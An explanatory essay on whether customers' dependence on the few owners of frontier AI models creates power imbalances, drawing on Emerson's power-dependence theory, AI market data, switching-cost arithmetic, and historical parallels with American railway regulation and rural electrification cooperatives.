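# Dependence on the owners of advanced AI and the risk of a new class division

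## What it means to depend on AI that someone else owns

People, firms and countries depend on the owners of advanced AI when they do important work with models that belong to somebody else. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, own the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Most of these are closed, meaning customers can use them only through a service the owner controls. The owner sets the price and the terms, decides when to retire a version, and can turn a customer away. Some developers instead release open-weight models, publishing the numerical parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run under a licence. As firms and governments hand more of their work to AI, some writers have asked whether the gap between those who own the models and those who rent them could become a class division. Answering that requires knowing what exactly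 these companies' customers depend on, and how badly.

### From chips to users

Every answer from an AI model depends on a chain of companies. Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, install the chips in data centres and rent out their use. Developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, need this computing power ("compute") both to train a model and to produce its answers each time someone uses it, which engineers call inference. Application companies build the model into their own products through an API, the interface that carries requests from a customer's software to the supplier's computers. The users at the end of the chain range from students with a chatbot to government departments.

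In practice, the AI supply chain looks more like a web. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and found about 9,700 organisations with a reported tie to another. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are at the centre by most measures. To measure how concentrated the ties are, the researchers squared each company's share of all reported ties, added the squares, and calculated how many companies of equal size would give the same total. The result was about 18 for compute and hardware, out of 740 companies, and about 28 for models, out of 1,204. These figures count reported deals regardless of their size, and the researchers expect that shares of revenue would be even more concentrated.

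Companies that own AI models often depend on other companies themselves. OpenAI has committed to buy a further $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services, according to an October 2025 entry in the same dataset, and Microsoft has invested more than $13bn in OpenAI. Meta signed a $10bn cloud contract with Google, its competitor in AI. Reports link Anthropic to Google in 44 separate months, sometimes as a customer and sometimes as a company Google has invested in. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model than IBM's own. A client of IBM may therefore rely on OpenAI, whichever cloud OpenAI uses, and that cloud's chip suppliers, Nvidia and TSMC, without having a contract with any of them.

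### Power as the other side of need

Microsoft needs OpenAI's orders and OpenAI needs Microsoft's data centres, so it is not obvious which of them has the upper hand. The American sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory for cases like this. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relation and that calling someone powerful means little until one adds "over whom". One party's dependence on another, he proposed, rises with how much it has invested in goals that the other can help or hinder, and falls with how easily it can reach those goals elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too: an alternative that exists but is ruinous to adopt gives little protection. Power is then the same quantity seen from the opposite side. In Emerson's notation

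P(AB) = D(BA),

where P(AB) is A's power over B, the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and D(BA) is B's dependence on A.

OpenAI has a great deal of power over a start-up whose only product runs on its model, and very little over a law firm that uses the same model to tidy up emails. The start-up also has power over OpenAI, but hardly any, because losing its payments would barely affect OpenAI. Emerson called the difference between two parties' power over each other a power advantage. It explains why a supplier can depend heavily on its customers as a group but very little on any one of them.

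Emerson's scheme also gives the weaker party four ways to correct the imbalance. A customer can want the service less, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the supplier, or join with other customers so that the supplier can no longer play one off against another. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, where the weaker party adapts so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. A firm that reorganises its work around a supplier's latest terms has done only this, and it remains just as exposed the next time the terms change.

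Emerson argued that power exists as a potential even when nobody uses it, but he did not say whether unused power is objectionable. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that it can be. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere tomorrow and only his own good nature prevents it. Pettit calls this domination, and it depends on whether the stronger party is accountable to anyone for how it uses its discretion. A supplier has this kind of discretion if its terms let it cut off a customer at any time on its own judgement, even if it has never done so. A notice period that a court will enforce removes some of that discretion, even if the supplier behaves exactly as before.

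Following Emerson, an owner's power to refuse service becomes worth worrying about as customers need the service more and switching gets harder. A corner bakery may also refuse to serve a customer tomorrow, but nobody calls it a master, because there is another bakery across the road and bread for one morning is a small thing. How much customers need AI, and how hard it is for them to switch, varies from one customer to the next and can partly be calculated.

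### Who develops, who serves, who decides

People who call AI "concentrated" and people who call it widely spread are often both right, because they are talking about different things. A forum essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates concentration in developing models, in running them as a service, and in deciding what they do. Development can be concentrated even when hosting is not. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) notes that customers of one large marketplace could get GPT-5, a closed model, from only two suppliers, its developer OpenAI and OpenAI's partner Microsoft. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a single Chinese developer, so a user who had a dispute with one host could switch to any of the other fifteen.

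On the third count, the essay argues that control is still fairly diffuse, since hundreds of millions of users choose the tasks. A reader objected that the owner's control comes first, because whoever develops or hosts a model can cut off access, so users have control only as long as the owner allows it. The author replied by comparing AI hosts to Amazon, which has final control over the servers it rents out but makes its money from rent and leaves its customers alone. The author added that contract law could bind an AI host as it binds a bank that holds someone's account.

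The answer responds well to the fear that an owner will cut off everyone, but it offers much less reassurance to a single customer. Amazon's revenue would collapse if it evicted all its tenants but would barely change if it evicted one, so it has what Emerson calls a power advantage over each of them. The comparison with a bank account is more reassuring, but only where the law or the contract provides the necessary protection. The author concedes that someone could believe control was widely spread and discover in a conflict that it never had been.

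### What a supplier can charge, and what it can take away

Suppose a firm pays $1.0m a year to use an AI model. A rival supplier offers an equally good one at the same price, but moving would cost the firm a one-time $0.6m because its engineers would have to rewrite the instructions they had tuned to the old model, test the new one on the firm's own tasks, and fix whatever breaks. Economists call this a switching cost. The firm looks three years ahead and, for simplicity, treats a dollar in year three as equal to a dollar today.

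Moving would cost it $3.0m in fees plus $0.6m, or $3.6m over the three years. It will therefore stay put as long as its present supplier charges no more than $1.2m a year. If the present model is also worth $0.3m a year more to the firm than the rival's, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes, the ceiling rises to $1.5m. In general:

highest yearly price = rival's yearly price + yearly difference in value + (moving cost ÷ years of use)

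If the firm expects to change models again after a year, it must recover the whole $0.6m cost of moving in that year. Assuming the two models are equally good, this raises the ceiling on the current supplier's price from $1.2m to $1.6m. Rapid progress among rivals therefore makes each move harder to justify, even though it gives the customer more alternatives. But a rival that badly wants the business can offer to pay the moving cost, which removes the current supplier's room to overcharge.

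So price competition limits what a supplier can charge. In the simplest version of the example, the limit is $0.2m a year above the rival's price, or $0.6m over three years. These figures do not measure the firm's dependence, because the calculation assumes that the firm chooses when to move and can keep the old model running until the new one is ready.

Suppose instead that the supplier cuts the firm off overnight. Moving takes three months, and the firm's product, which cannot run without a model, earns $0.5m a month after expenses. The firm loses $1.5m in earnings and still has to pay the $0.6m cost of moving. The total is $2.1m, three and a half times the most the supplier could have extracted through the price. This excludes the loss of any customers who leave in the meantime and do not return. The supplier loses a $1.0m account. Three months' notice would save the firm the $1.5m, leaving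 only the cost of moving. If the rival also has to stop serving the firm that day, for example because one government order covers both suppliers, the firm has nowhere to move and the formula does not apply.

Price data are plentiful, but they are a poor measure of the risk that an owner will withdraw the service, because a firm can pay a competitive price every month until the service stops.

### Why so few companies own frontier models

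How many AI providers customers can choose from depends on how many companies can afford to build a frontier model. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, attribute the small number to the structure of the costs. Training a model requires an enormous expense before the first sale, while adapting it to a particular trade costs far less and answering one more request costs little. They cite estimates of about $100m to train GPT-4 in 2022 and about $630m for Google's Gemini in 2023, roughly three-quarters of the latter for compute. Spread over a million paying customers, $630m is $630 each, but over a hundred million it is $6.30. Whoever has the most customers can therefore charge the least and still recover the cost, an effect economists call economies of scale. Owners also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can check computer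 code, plan a holiday and edit a contract, and so attract customers from almost every industry at once.

The cost of entering the market has also been rising. The research group Epoch estimated in 2023 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 3.1-fold a year, on average, for fifteen years. At that rate, costs rise more than two-thousandfold in seven years, and Vipra and Korinek extrapolate that a single model might cost over $1tn before 2030. They call the extrapolation naive and point out that no industry can grow faster than the wider economy for ever. Even much slower growth would keep most would-be entrants out.

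Owning several steps in the chain adds to the advantage. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud, trains its own models and puts them into its search engine and office software. Nvidia sells chips and offers models too. This can be good for customers, since a company that supplies itself does not add a profit margin at every step. But a developer may have to buy compute from a company that would prefer it to fail. Contracts can have a similar effect without a merger. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI originally came with the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services, though by 2026 OpenAI was also selling its models through Google Cloud, according to records collected by Cen and colleagues.

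Vipra and Korinek predicted a two-tier market, in which the few firms at the top would have some market power and the rest would compete fiercely. In early 2024, however, OpenAI and Google were competing so hard that their prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Vipra and Korinek thought there would have been little to worry about had that lasted.

### Rivalry among the owners

The fact that few companies own advanced AI does not prove that they have power over their customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable sign of market power, since firms may have won their customers by being efficient. To judge whether the owners have that power, one has to look at what buyers do when they have a choice.

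Nagle, of MIT, and Yue, of Georgia Tech, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Between May and September 2025, closed models took about 96% of the revenue there and handled about 80% of the tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers measure and bill usage. Yet open-weight models cost about a sixth as much and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Buyers often paid more for a closed model even when an open-weight one was cheaper and better on the researchers' measures.

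Something other than price and test scores kept OpenRouter's customers on closed models. It may have been switching costs, trust in a familiar brand, reluctance to use Chinese models, or qualities that the tests miss, and Nagle and Yue say they cannot tell these apart. OpenRouter handled slightly under 1% of the market, and its customers had sought out a service that makes switching easy, so ordinary buyers may well be more attached to closed models. On the other hand, the figures leave out everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

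The usage figure is now out of date. The software company Vercel runs a similar gateway, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts open-weight models at 36% of the gateway's tokens in July 2026, up from 11% in April. On OpenRouter itself, the investor Tunguz found in a 2026 snapshot that open-weight models handled 69% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. The two platforms have different customers and count differently, so their figures don't form a single trend, but the open-weight share is clearly rising.

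Spending has shifted much less toward open-weight models, which accounted for a record 8.6% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July. Anthropic alone received 65% of spending for 30% of the tokens, at an average price per token 4.4 times that of all other providers. This is close to the two tiers that Vipra and Korinek expected, although customers have begun to use two recent open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, for expensive work at prices far above DeepSeek's.

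The lead in usage changes hands unusually quickly. Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models and developers in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud.

Prices for any given level of ability have dropped just as fast. The Toulouse School of Economics, in *How should AI be priced?*, reports that ability on a par with GPT-4 lost around 90% of its price in its first sixteen months on the market, and a later version of the turnover study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, puts the total fall in the price of a given level of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. (The average price that customers actually pay is another matter. It fell 13.6% on Vercel's gateway in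 July, but only because they sent more of their work to cheap models. With June's mix of models it would have stood still.)

Vercel, which sells a service that lets customers change models with one line of code, concludes that "nothing locks a customer in". The line of code was never the expensive part of moving, but Vercel's customers do move. Among teams with substantial use in both June and July, three in four shifted at least a tenth of their usage between models, and three in five shifted at least a quarter. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that its heaviest workloads draw on more than thirty models on average. Fradkin (2025) had already found in *Demand for LLMs* that many applications on OpenRouter use several models at once. For firms like these, the $0.6m in the example is far too high, and a supplier that misbehaved would lose them within weeks.

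Firms that keep a second AI supplier in reserve are probably not typical. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model had risen, but that most firms still concentrated their use on a single one. They thought this looked more like experimenting than keeping a backup. A firm that relies mostly on one model benefits from the price war like any other, but it has no working alternative when it needs one, because it has never built one.

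Even a firm that keeps a second supplier may be less safe than it looks. Both suppliers may rent from the same cloud, nearly all model owners need chips from the same few makers, and most of the strongest closed models come from companies under one government's authority. Competition among the owners keeps prices down and products improving, and a firm choosing its first supplier in 2026 is in a strong position. Once it has built its product around that supplier's model, however, it faces the same risk as the firm in the example, which pays a fair price for its model but would lose $2.1m if access ended suddenly.

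## Railways and American farmers, 1870 to 1906

Grain farmers in the American Midwest of the 1870s could not move their farms, so where only one railway stopped at the nearest town, they could sell very little without it. A software firm that has built its product around one AI model usually has more choice, because it can rebuild the product around another model, at a cost. The farmers' campaign against the way railways used their position led Congress to regulate an industry for the first time.

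### One way to market

Farmers' dependence on the railways began as a good bargain. Before the railway came, a farm far from navigable water grew mostly what the household and its neighbours could use, because carting corn a long way cost more than the corn would fetch. Once trains ran to Chicago, the same land could help feed New York. Farmers planted more grain and bought land, often with borrowed money, at prices that made sense only if the trains kept running. By then they could not go back to the old way of farming without heavy losses.

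Farmers also needed a grain elevator, a tall warehouse that lifted grain by steam power, stored it in bins and emptied it into railway cars or ships. A small station might have only one. Chicago had fourteen in 1874, but nine firms controlled them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The firms agreed their storage charges every year and published them in January. The elevators stood between the railway tracks and the harbour, so a farmer who disliked the price had no easy way round them. By 1868, according to *American Heritage*, five firms dominated the trade and each owned part of the other four.

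Railway rates were harder to understand. On the same day, the Wabash railway charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and $65 to carry the same weight and class of freight from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer New York. Both rates appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886). If the load was corn, the shipper at Gilman paid about 14 cents a bushel and the one at Peoria about 8.

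A railway could profit from charging more for the shorter trip. Suppose a rival line at Peoria charges $39 and no second line competes at Gilman. (The rates are real, but the rest of this example is invented.) The railway has to match $39 at Peoria. If the trip adds $30 to its expenses, it still earns $9 towards the cost of its track, so it takes the business. A farmer at Gilman could cart the corn ten miles to a town with a competing line. At 20 cents per ton per mile, carting 13 tons would cost $26, so the railway can charge up to $39 + $26 = $65 before carting becomes cheaper for the farmer. As with the firm choosing between AI models, the most the railway can charge is the rival's price plus the cost of reaching the rival.

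According to a teaching text from Oxford University Press, competition could push long-haul rates below cost, and short-haul customers made up the difference. That correctly describes the railways' accounts, but it doesn't explain the price at Gilman, because a railway that can get $65 there will charge it whether or not it is losing money at Peoria. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) show formally in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* that an unregulated railway sets the prices for two towns independently if carrying freight for one does not affect the cost of carrying it for the other.

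### Secret rebates and the oil refiners

Railways also charged different prices to customers in the same town. They published an open rate, then quietly refunded part of it to favoured shippers. Tarbell (1904), in *The Rise of the Standard Oil Company*, describes a Cleveland refiner who complained in about 1868 that a competitor was getting better terms. The railway's agent did not deny it, and offered him a rebate too, of 15 cents on the 40-cent rate for each barrel of crude oil.

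In January 1872 three railway systems signed secret contracts that went much further. The other party was the South Improvement Company, a group of refiners in which John D. Rockefeller and his associates held 900 of the 2,000 shares. Its members would get a rebate on their own oil. They would also get a "drawback", a payment from the railway on every barrel that their competitors shipped. Tarbell gives the rates per barrel:

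| Route | Outsider pays | Member pays | Company receives on each outsider's barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil, wells to Cleveland | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Refined oil, Cleveland to New York | $2.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Crude oil, wells to New York | $2.56 | $1.50 | $1.06 |

An outsider in Cleveland would have paid $2.80 to bring in a barrel of oil and send it on to New York, ignoring the oil lost in refining. A member would have paid $1.90, and the company would have collected another 90 cents for each barrel the outsider shipped this way. The railways also agreed to send the company daily waybills showing who was shipping oil, how much and to whom. They promised to raise or lower their rates, as far as the law allowed, to protect the company from competition.

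In return, the refiners would divide their freight among the railways in agreed proportions, which would end the railways' price war. The railways had said they wanted every existing refiner admitted on equal terms, but according to Tarbell this condition was only verbal.

No oil ever moved under these contracts. Oil producers found out about them and refused to sell to the company's members, and in April, as PBS recounts, Pennsylvania's legislature repealed the company's charter. By then most of Rockefeller's competitors in Cleveland had given up. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, cites the Supreme Court's later account that Standard Oil acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries in 1871 and 1872. Standard's lawyers replied that some of the purchases came before the contracts. Crane answers that the terms were settled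 in late 1871, that rumours were already spreading, and that Rockefeller used the scheme to persuade owners to sell. The unused contracts illustrate Emerson's claim that power exists before anybody uses it.

Rockefeller defended rebates as ordinary discounts for quantity, and the argument had some merit. Standard promised one railway sixty carloads a day, enough to run whole trains of oil. The railway's executives claimed that this would cut a car's round trip to New York from thirty days to ten and reduce the investment they needed from $900,000 to $300,000. Crane accepts that such savings could justify part of the rebates, but finds little evidence that the discounts matched the savings. Drawbacks, which paid a large shipper whenever a smaller competitor shipped a barrel, are much harder to defend, because any savings the large shipper brought the railway came from its own oil.

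### From the Granger laws to the Hepburn Act

Midwestern farmers had begun organising in the 1860s in a movement called the Grange. In the 1870s, state legislatures under its influence passed the Granger laws. Illinois capped the charges of large grain elevators in 1871 and required their owners to get a licence. It also barred railways from charging as much for a shorter trip as for a longer one in the same direction, with fines of up to $5,000 and triple damages for the injured shipper. Its 1870 constitution had already required railways to deliver grain to any elevator their tracks could reach, so that they could not steer all the business to a favourite.

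Munn and Scott, a Chicago elevator firm, refused to get the licence and argued that the price cap deprived it of its property. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1877 by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Waite relied on an old rule of English common law. Lord Hale had written in the seventeenth century that a wharf owner could charge whatever customers would pay if the port had other wharves, but had to keep to reasonable charges if it had none. A public ferry had to run at proper times and take only a reasonable toll. Innkeepers and common carriers, meaning businesses that transport goods for the public, had similar obligations, and the lawyers for Illinois pointed out that carriers also had to accept everyone's goods on equal terms. These obligations are the origin of what lawyers now call a duty to serve.

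Waite thought the Chicago elevators had a "virtual" monopoly and stood in the same position as the only wharf. Justice Field, dissenting, thought the majority's reasoning had no limit. It would let a legislature fix every rent in the state, he wrote, because the public has a greater interest in housing than in grain storage. Waite conceded that legislatures might abuse the power and told voters to deal with that at the polls. He added that an owner could escape the regulation by closing the business.

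After *Munn*, states could set maximum prices for elevators and regulate railways, but the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes the state commissions as ineffective, incompetent and even corrupt. In 1886 the *Wabash* decision took away much of what they had been trying to regulate. The Court held that Illinois could regulate a shipment from Cairo to Chicago but not one from Gilman to New York, even within Illinois, because only Congress could regulate trade between states. Much of the Midwest's grain was going to the Atlantic coast, so the farmers needed a federal law.

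Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act within months. It required "reasonable and just" rates and banned rebates, undue preferences, and charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same line. Railways had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice of any increase. They could no longer agree to divide traffic or revenue among themselves, a practice known as "pooling". A new five-member Interstate Commerce Commission could investigate complaints and examine the companies' books.

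Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 left the Commission with little power over rates. In the first, involving the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway, the Court held that the Commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. The second, the Alabama Midland case, concerned freight rates that were higher to Troy than to Montgomery, which was farther along the line. The Act banned charging more for the shorter trip only under "substantially similar circumstances", and the Court ruled that competition at Montgomery could make the circumstances different. Competition at the farther town was the usual reason for such rates, so the exception covered most of the cases farmers had complained about.

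Congress repaired the law in stages. Until 1903, as Crane notes, the Act punished railways for giving secret discounts but generally did not punish shippers for taking them. The Elkins Act made shippers punishable too. In 1906 the Hepburn Act let the Commission set a maximum rate after a complaint and a hearing, and its orders took effect unless a court suspended them. Before then, the Commission had to go to court to enforce its orders, and the railway could keep charging the old rate in the meantime. The Hepburn Act also barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, such as coal from their own mines, because a railway that sold coal had an incentive to overcharge other mines for transport. The ban on charging more for a shorter trip did not regain its force until 1910.

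### What the railways were worth to farmland

The railways that angered farmers had also made their land far more valuable. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated by how much. They mapped the country's railways and waterways and calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They used these routes to calculate each county's "market access", which is higher when the county can reach large markets cheaply. They then compared changes in market access with changes in farmland value as the network grew between 1870 and 1890. A 1% rise in market access went with a rise of about 1.1% in land value.

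In a 2013 study that removed every railway from the 1890 map and recalculated the routes, the total value of American farmland fell by 64%. The version published in 2016 puts the loss at about 60%. According to the 2013 version, extending the canals would have recovered only 13% of the loss, and improving country roads 20%. The economic historian Robert Fogel had earlier argued that railways made little difference to American growth, so the size of the effect is disputed.

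If Donaldson and Hornbeck are right, their estimate measures both how much farmers had gained from the railways and how badly they needed them. Farmers gained even at the rates they complained about, since land prices in 1890 reflected what railways actually charged. They could not easily refuse those rates, because canals and wagons were such poor substitutes. However, the estimate covers the loss of the whole network, and a farmer with a second line nearby depended much less on any one railway. It also measures gains to landowners, and tenants might have lost the benefit to higher rents.

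### Who gained from regulation

For a long time historians saw the federal regulation of railways in 1887 as a victory for farmers and other shippers. Kolko (2015), in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916*, first published in 1965, argued that the railways had encouraged federal regulation because they wanted the government to provide the stability they could not achieve themselves. They had repeatedly agreed to keep long-haul rates high, then undercut each other. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

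Harbeson's *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1967) defended the older view. The Act gives that view some support because it banned pooling, which a railway cartel would hardly have asked Congress to do. Econlib's *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"* objects that Kolko treated all commissions alike, when some could only publicise complaints and others could set rates. A railway might back a weak commission to avoid a strong one, or accept stricter national rules to escape a different set in every state. Neither would show that it wanted regulation for its own sake.

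Gilligan and colleagues think both camps are partly right, because interests differed among railways and among shippers. Suppose the Act forces the Wabash to charge Peoria and Gilman the same, and the rate settles at $50. Gilman saves $15 a carload and Peoria pays $11 more. If Peoria still ships two carloads for every one from Gilman, the railway takes in $150 for every three carloads instead of $143. A rival would normally undercut the $50 rate at Peoria, but if it has a captive town of its own, it must now cut the rate there too, so it competes less hard.

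Short-haul rates fell after 1887 and long-haul rates rose, although some historians attribute the rise to general market conditions. Gilligan and colleagues inferred from share prices that short-haul shippers and some railways gained from the Act. They found no sign that it had helped railways collude. But share prices reflect what investors expected, and investors in 1887 could not know what the Supreme Court would do ten years later. On this evidence, "capture" is too simple a word for the Act. It gave the farmers at Gilman something they badly wanted, probably partly at the expense of shippers at Peoria.

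### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer can do much of what the railways did to their customers. It can give a large customer a discount without the customer's smaller competitors knowing. It can also sell a model to companies whose products compete with its own, much as railways that owned coal mines carried coal for competing mines. Its billing records then show how quickly a competitor is growing, which is roughly what the South Improvement Company hoped to learn from the railways' waybills.

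Gilman's farmers could not get a second railway unless somebody laid track, whereas an AI customer anywhere with an internet connection can send requests to a data centre on another continent. If the model is open-weight, the customer can often choose between hosts too. A closed model is more like the railway, since its owner controls every route to it, but the customer can still choose a different model.

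Fixed track also gave farmers some protection that AI customers lack. The Wabash could not move its rails to another town, so it needed Gilman's corn almost as much as Gilman needed its trains. Although the railway had good reason to overcharge the town, it had very little reason to stop serving it. An AI company that turns a customer away can use the same chips to serve somebody else the next day.

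## Bringing electricity to American farms, 1930 to 1955

Unlike the farmers around Gilman, who could at least buy the service they overpaid for, most American farmers in 1930 could not get electricity at a price they could afford. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that about 85% of nonfarm homes had electricity by then, up from 5% in 1900, but fewer than 10% of farms did. By 1960 nearly every farm had it too, much of it over lines that farmers owned and had paid for with federal loans.

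### Three customers to a mile

Engineers had known since 1915 how to send power a hundred miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. The obstacle was the cost of local lines. A 1925 General Electric publication reported that a mile of line served 50 to 200 customers in a city and about three in the country. A mile of rural line cost $1,500 to $2,000 to build, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the official history of the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that later took on the problem.

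Suppose a mile of power line costs $2,000. A hundred city customers sharing it would pay $20 each, while three farms would pay $667 each. If the company spread the cost over 25 years at 6% interest, each city customer would pay about $1.60 a year for the line and each farm about $52, not including electricity. Companies often asked farmers to pay the whole cost of the line in advance, then charged them more for electricity than customers in town.

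The engineer Morris Cooke (1935) pointed out in *Electrifying the Countryside* that large factories got better terms because they could build their own power plants if the electric company refused them a good rate. Few farmers could threaten to do the same. Under 4% of farms owned a generator in 1930, probably because generators cost so much.

The companies had some evidence that serving farms would be unprofitable. Their trade association supervised the building of lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. In another trial, near Red Wing, Minnesota, farms used 50% more electricity than the organisers had predicted. But the farmers had free use of the appliances, so the trial is better evidence of what equipped farms would use than of what ordinary farmers would buy.

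In 1935 a committee of utilities told the government that nearly all the farms that needed electricity for their main work already had it. At the time, 89% of farms had no electric service. Cooke replied that in the Mississippi Valley, seven farms had cars and four had telephones for every one that had electricity. Many farmers could evidently afford expensive machines when they were available to buy.

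### Holding companies and the Act of 1935

By the early 1930s a few holding companies controlled most of the private electricity industry. A holding company exists to own shares in other companies, and financiers arranged them in pyramids, in which holding companies owned shares in other holding companies.

Suppose a power company owns $100m of plants and wires, paid for with $60m from bonds and non-voting shares and $40m from voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying just over half the voting shares, for about $20m. If the holding company raises this $20m in the same proportions, only $8m comes from voting shares, so a second holding company can control the first for about $4m. If the second raises its $4m the same way, an investor can control it, and through it the power company, for about $0.8m. Each added holding company cuts the investment needed for control to a fifth.

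The layers magnified losses as well. Each company had to pay its bondholders before its shareholders, so a modest fall in the power company's profits could wipe out the dividends at the top. When Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932, many small investors lost their savings. Critics also objected to holding companies selling management and engineering services to the power companies they controlled, because the holding companies could overcharge and the power companies could pass the cost on to households. State regulators had trouble checking bills from a holding company in another state.

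The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 put these dealings under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market. Its most disputed clause, which opponents called the "death sentence", required the Commission to generally limit each group to one connected power system and to remove the upper layers of the tallest pyramids. Another part of the law put wholesale electricity sales between states under a different federal agency. State regulators could not regulate these sales, much as they could not regulate interstate rail freight after *Wabash*. Congress repealed the holding company law in 2005.

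Breaking up the large utility holding companies did not bring electricity to farms. Farm areas had only three customers per mile of line, so a small independent utility had as little reason to serve them as a holding company's subsidiary did.

### Farmers who owned the wires

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 and put Cooke in charge. The money came from a programme of unemployment relief, but Cooke insisted on lending it. According to *Bias Against Rural America Hampered Electrification*, an article on the cooperatives' history, he expected private power companies to do 90% of the work. Few applied, and those that did proposed rates too high for him to consider. In 1936 Congress told the REA to favour public bodies and non-profit groups. The agency could lend for 25 years at roughly the government's cost of borrowing.

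About 90% of the money lent by the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) went to cooperatives, which are companies owned by their customers (Kitchens and Fishback, *Flip the Switch*, 2013). A few local farmers would sign up their neighbours at $5 each, sketch a route on a road map, and persuade landowners to let the line cross their fields for free. The REA was likely to approve the loan if they found three members per mile of line. A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, three-quarters of them farms. The farmers were not personally liable for the debt and risked only their $5.

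REA engineers also made the lines much cheaper. Stronger wire let them use 18 poles a mile instead of 30, and crews followed one another along the road, each doing a single job. By 1939 a mile cost less than $825. With three customers to the mile, each customer's share fell from $667 to $275. At the REA's interest rate of about 3%, that came to roughly $16 a year, compared with $52 before. Most of the saving came from cheaper construction, but the loans also mattered because a new cooperative of farmers might not have found a private lender at all.

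Farmers owned the company, but those who lived far from the line still faced extra costs. A Georgia farmer who offered his $5 learned that his house was too far from the line and that an extension would cost him $165. He spent $50 to roll the house across the fields to the line instead, and came back with his $5 a week after his first visit.

Most cooperatives owned wires but no power plant, so they had to buy electricity wholesale, often from the kind of company that had declined to serve them. Power made up about three-quarters of their payments. The REA turned down projects whose wholesale price was too high, and it could lend a cooperative money for its own diesel generators. Sometimes the suggestion of such a loan was enough to make a company lower its price. Only about 3.7% of the early loans paid for power plants.

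Some private companies fought back by sending people to the founding meetings to frighten farmers about the debt, and by building what cooperatives called "spite lines" through the most profitable part of a planned service area. Suppose a cooperative plans ten miles of line for 32 customers at $825 a mile, or about $258 each. A company then builds a line along the two miles with the most customers and takes 12 of the 32. The other 20 must share the cost of the remaining eight miles, at $330 each, and with only 2.5 customers per mile, the cooperative may no longer get its loan.

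By 1940 REA loans had helped connect about 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number with electricity in 1935. Competition also pushed private companies to extend their own rural lines. The war then halted most construction. In 1944 Congress cut the interest rate on REA loans to 2% and allowed 35 years for repayment. When the war ended, about 2.5m farm families, mainly in thinly settled areas, still had no electricity. By June 1949 more than 78% of farms had service. By 1955 the REA had financed over 1.4m miles of line, serving 4.8m rural customers.

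### What electricity did for the farms

Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people each to see whether those that received more REA money per farm did better over the 1930s. The REA preferred places near existing power lines, where projects cost less, so the researchers adjusted for distance from the grid and other New Deal spending. They also checked the 1920s, before the loans began, and found that the counties that later received more money had not already been doing better.

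In counties that got loans, they averaged $77 per farm in 1967 dollars. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that loans of this size raised the value of output per farm by about 5%. Output per farm still fell by 5% during the Depression, but without the loans it would have fallen by about 10%. The loans also explain about 13% of the decline in infant mortality in those counties. Effects outside farming were generally small. The loans cost taxpayers little, since fewer than 1% of borrowers were behind on repaying principal at the end of 1942.

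Lewis and Severnini studied the effects of electrification using the location of power plants instead of loans. More than 600 large plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Rural customers used less than a tenth of a typical plant's output, so companies had little reason to consider farmers when choosing sites. Whether a farming county ended up near a plant was therefore partly luck. Across 2,162 rural counties, those that gained a nearby plant saw farmland values and farm employment rise relative to the rest, but not local incomes.

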